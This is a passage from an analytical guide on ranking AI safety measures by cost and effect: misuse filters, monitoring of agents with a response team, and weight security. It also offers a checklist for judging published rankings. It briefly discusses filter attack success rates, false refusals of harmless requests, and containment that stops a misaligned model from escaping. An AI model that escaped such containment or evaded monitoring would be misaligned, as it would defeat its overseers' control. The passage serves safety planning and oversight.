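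The $20 million also leaves out the business lost when the filter wrongly refuses customers. Anthropic's newer version refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests in a month of real use. If a request costs one cent to answer, the developer handles 40 billion a year and would wrongly refuse about 20 million. If each refusal loses 50 cents of business, the guess used earlier for a chatbot, refusals would cost $10 million a year, more than twice as much as the computing. The filter's total cost would rise to $70 million, or $3.5 million per 0.01 point. It would still rank above monitoring with the response team only if each refusal cost less than about 33 cents.

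The published tests give less evidence of the filter's effect. Anthropic's first version cut the success rate of test attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer version, found that judging each answer together with the question left 2.2 times fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt than judging them separately. Neither result means that a filter removes 95 percent of misuse risk, because these filters look only for certain weapons and can't stop someone who has stolen the model and runs it without them. The invented 20 percent could be too high or too low.

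The assumed overlap between the two filters may be too high. Anthropic found that its check on internal activity and its separate filter each caught things the other missed. A developer whose second filter works differently from its first might therefore gain much more than 0.03 points. It could test this by running both filters on the same attacks.

The $10 million estimate for the response team looks too low. IFP, a US think tank, estimated what the government's AI testing centre would need, and put the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than six people for five years. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays, so the team could just about manage. But IFP notes that senior researchers need more to turn down jobs in industry. At $500,000 each, the developer could afford only four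 people, and some alerts would arrive when nobody was on duty. If a proper team costs $20 million, the $60 million plan no longer fits the budget.

Whether $30 million is enough for monitoring depends on how much work the agents do. In an Anthropic experiment, using a smaller model to check a larger one added about 25 percent to the larger model's running cost. If monitoring adds the same proportion to the cost of running agents, $6 million a year would cover agents that cost $24 million a year to run. If the developer can reduce that proportion to 1 percent, as Anthropic did with its filters, the same $6 million would cover agents that cost $600 million a year to run.

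The invented $100 million for security is far too low for Level 5. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimates that full-scale facilities would require tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the US government own them. At $20 billion, security would cost $500 million per 0.01 point, and a single developer would have no reason to list it. The $100 million would have to pay for something more modest, which might be a step up from Levels 2 and 3, around where Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, guessed most leading developers were. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a determined state, so the benefit depends on who is likely to steal the model.

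The assumption that security reduces both risks has better support. Thiergart points out that thieves can strip the safeguards out of a stolen model, and that strong containment can stop a misaligned model from escaping, at least for a while. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues say that defences against the two threats overlap substantially. None of this shows that the reduction is 20 percent.

### A better way to publish the ranking

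The developer could publish a table like the next one instead of a curve. Its ranges are also invented, though the published costs influenced some of them. Tier 1 contains measures that are worth buying over most of their range. Tier 2 contains measures that are worth buying only under the conditions in the "Depends on" column. (These differ from Taylor's Pareto tiers, which compare money and emissions.)

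| Risk and tier | Measure | Cost | Points removed | Lead time | Depends on | Source of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, tier 1 | Output filter | $20–100 million | 0.10–0.30 | 3 months | Cost of wrong refusals | Cost: published computing figures. Effect: attack tests and expert judgement |
| Misuse, tier 2 | Second filter, added to the first | $10–50 million | 0.01–0.12 | 3 months | Little overlap between the filters | Cost: published computing figures. Effect: both filters run on the same attacks |
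| Loss of control, tier 1 | Monitoring with response team | $40–60 million | 0.05–0.25 | 1 year | Staff on duty at all hours | Cost: salaries and computing bills. Effect: staged incidents and expert judgement |
| Both, tier 2 | Stronger security | $100–300 million | 0–0.40 | 3 years | Danger arriving after year 3 | Cost: builders' quotes. Effect: expert judgement only |

Monitoring and the response team share a row because they are treated as one package. Security has a single row covering both risks, because listing it under each risk would count its full cost against only half of its benefit and make it look twice as expensive. The table does not rank measures within a tier. If ten measures against misuse had similar ranges, they would all be in tier 1, and the developer would choose between them by comparing plans.

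The developer should print three other things beside the table:

- the baseline of 1 percent for each risk over five years, with a range
- the best plan for each budget
- the point at which the order changes, where misuse risk is three-eighths of loss-of-control risk

IFP's budget for the testing centre is a good model for the last column. It estimates $26 million a year for a minimal centre and $84 million for a fully equipped one. IFP admits that using one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff. The calculations are in a public spreadsheet, so a reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it.

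Most of the information in the table would be new, because Saeri and colleagues' database of measures has no columns for cost or effect.

### Checks for judging someone else's ranking

A reader can find many of the faults in a ranking without redoing the analysis.

1. Check who is supposed to use it. Every measure should be something that person or organisation can do, and the costs should be theirs. A government-owned data centre doesn't belong on a developer's list.
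2. Check that each measure has a precise description. Saeri and colleagues found that different frameworks use "red teaming" for different actions by different people, so two estimates for it may not be about the same thing.
3. Look for measures that are already in place. Anthropic has used filters for biological weapons since mid-2025, so a company in its position would be deciding whether to add the second filter. In the example, that costs $3.3 million per 0.01 point instead of $0.67 million.
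4. Add up the blocks and compare the sum with an estimate for all the measures together. The blocks in the naive curve add up to 0.90 points, but the five measures together would remove about 0.70. If the publisher has no estimate for the whole set, it has probably ignored interactions.
5. Ask what the top measure would add if the second were already in place, and what else it needs in order to work.
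6. Divide the least certain number by five, then multiply it by five. If the recommended plan changes, the publisher should have said so.
7. Find the source and date of the numbers for the top few measures, and ask whether the source sells the measure or has to pay for it.
8. Look for lead times, and check whether the slow measures could still finish if they started today.
9. Look for a prediction that could turn out wrong within a year or so. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes recording predictions before experiments on how much AI helps hackers. A developer could similarly predict how many of 1,000 staged attacks will get past both filters, or how long its response team will take to shut down an agent.
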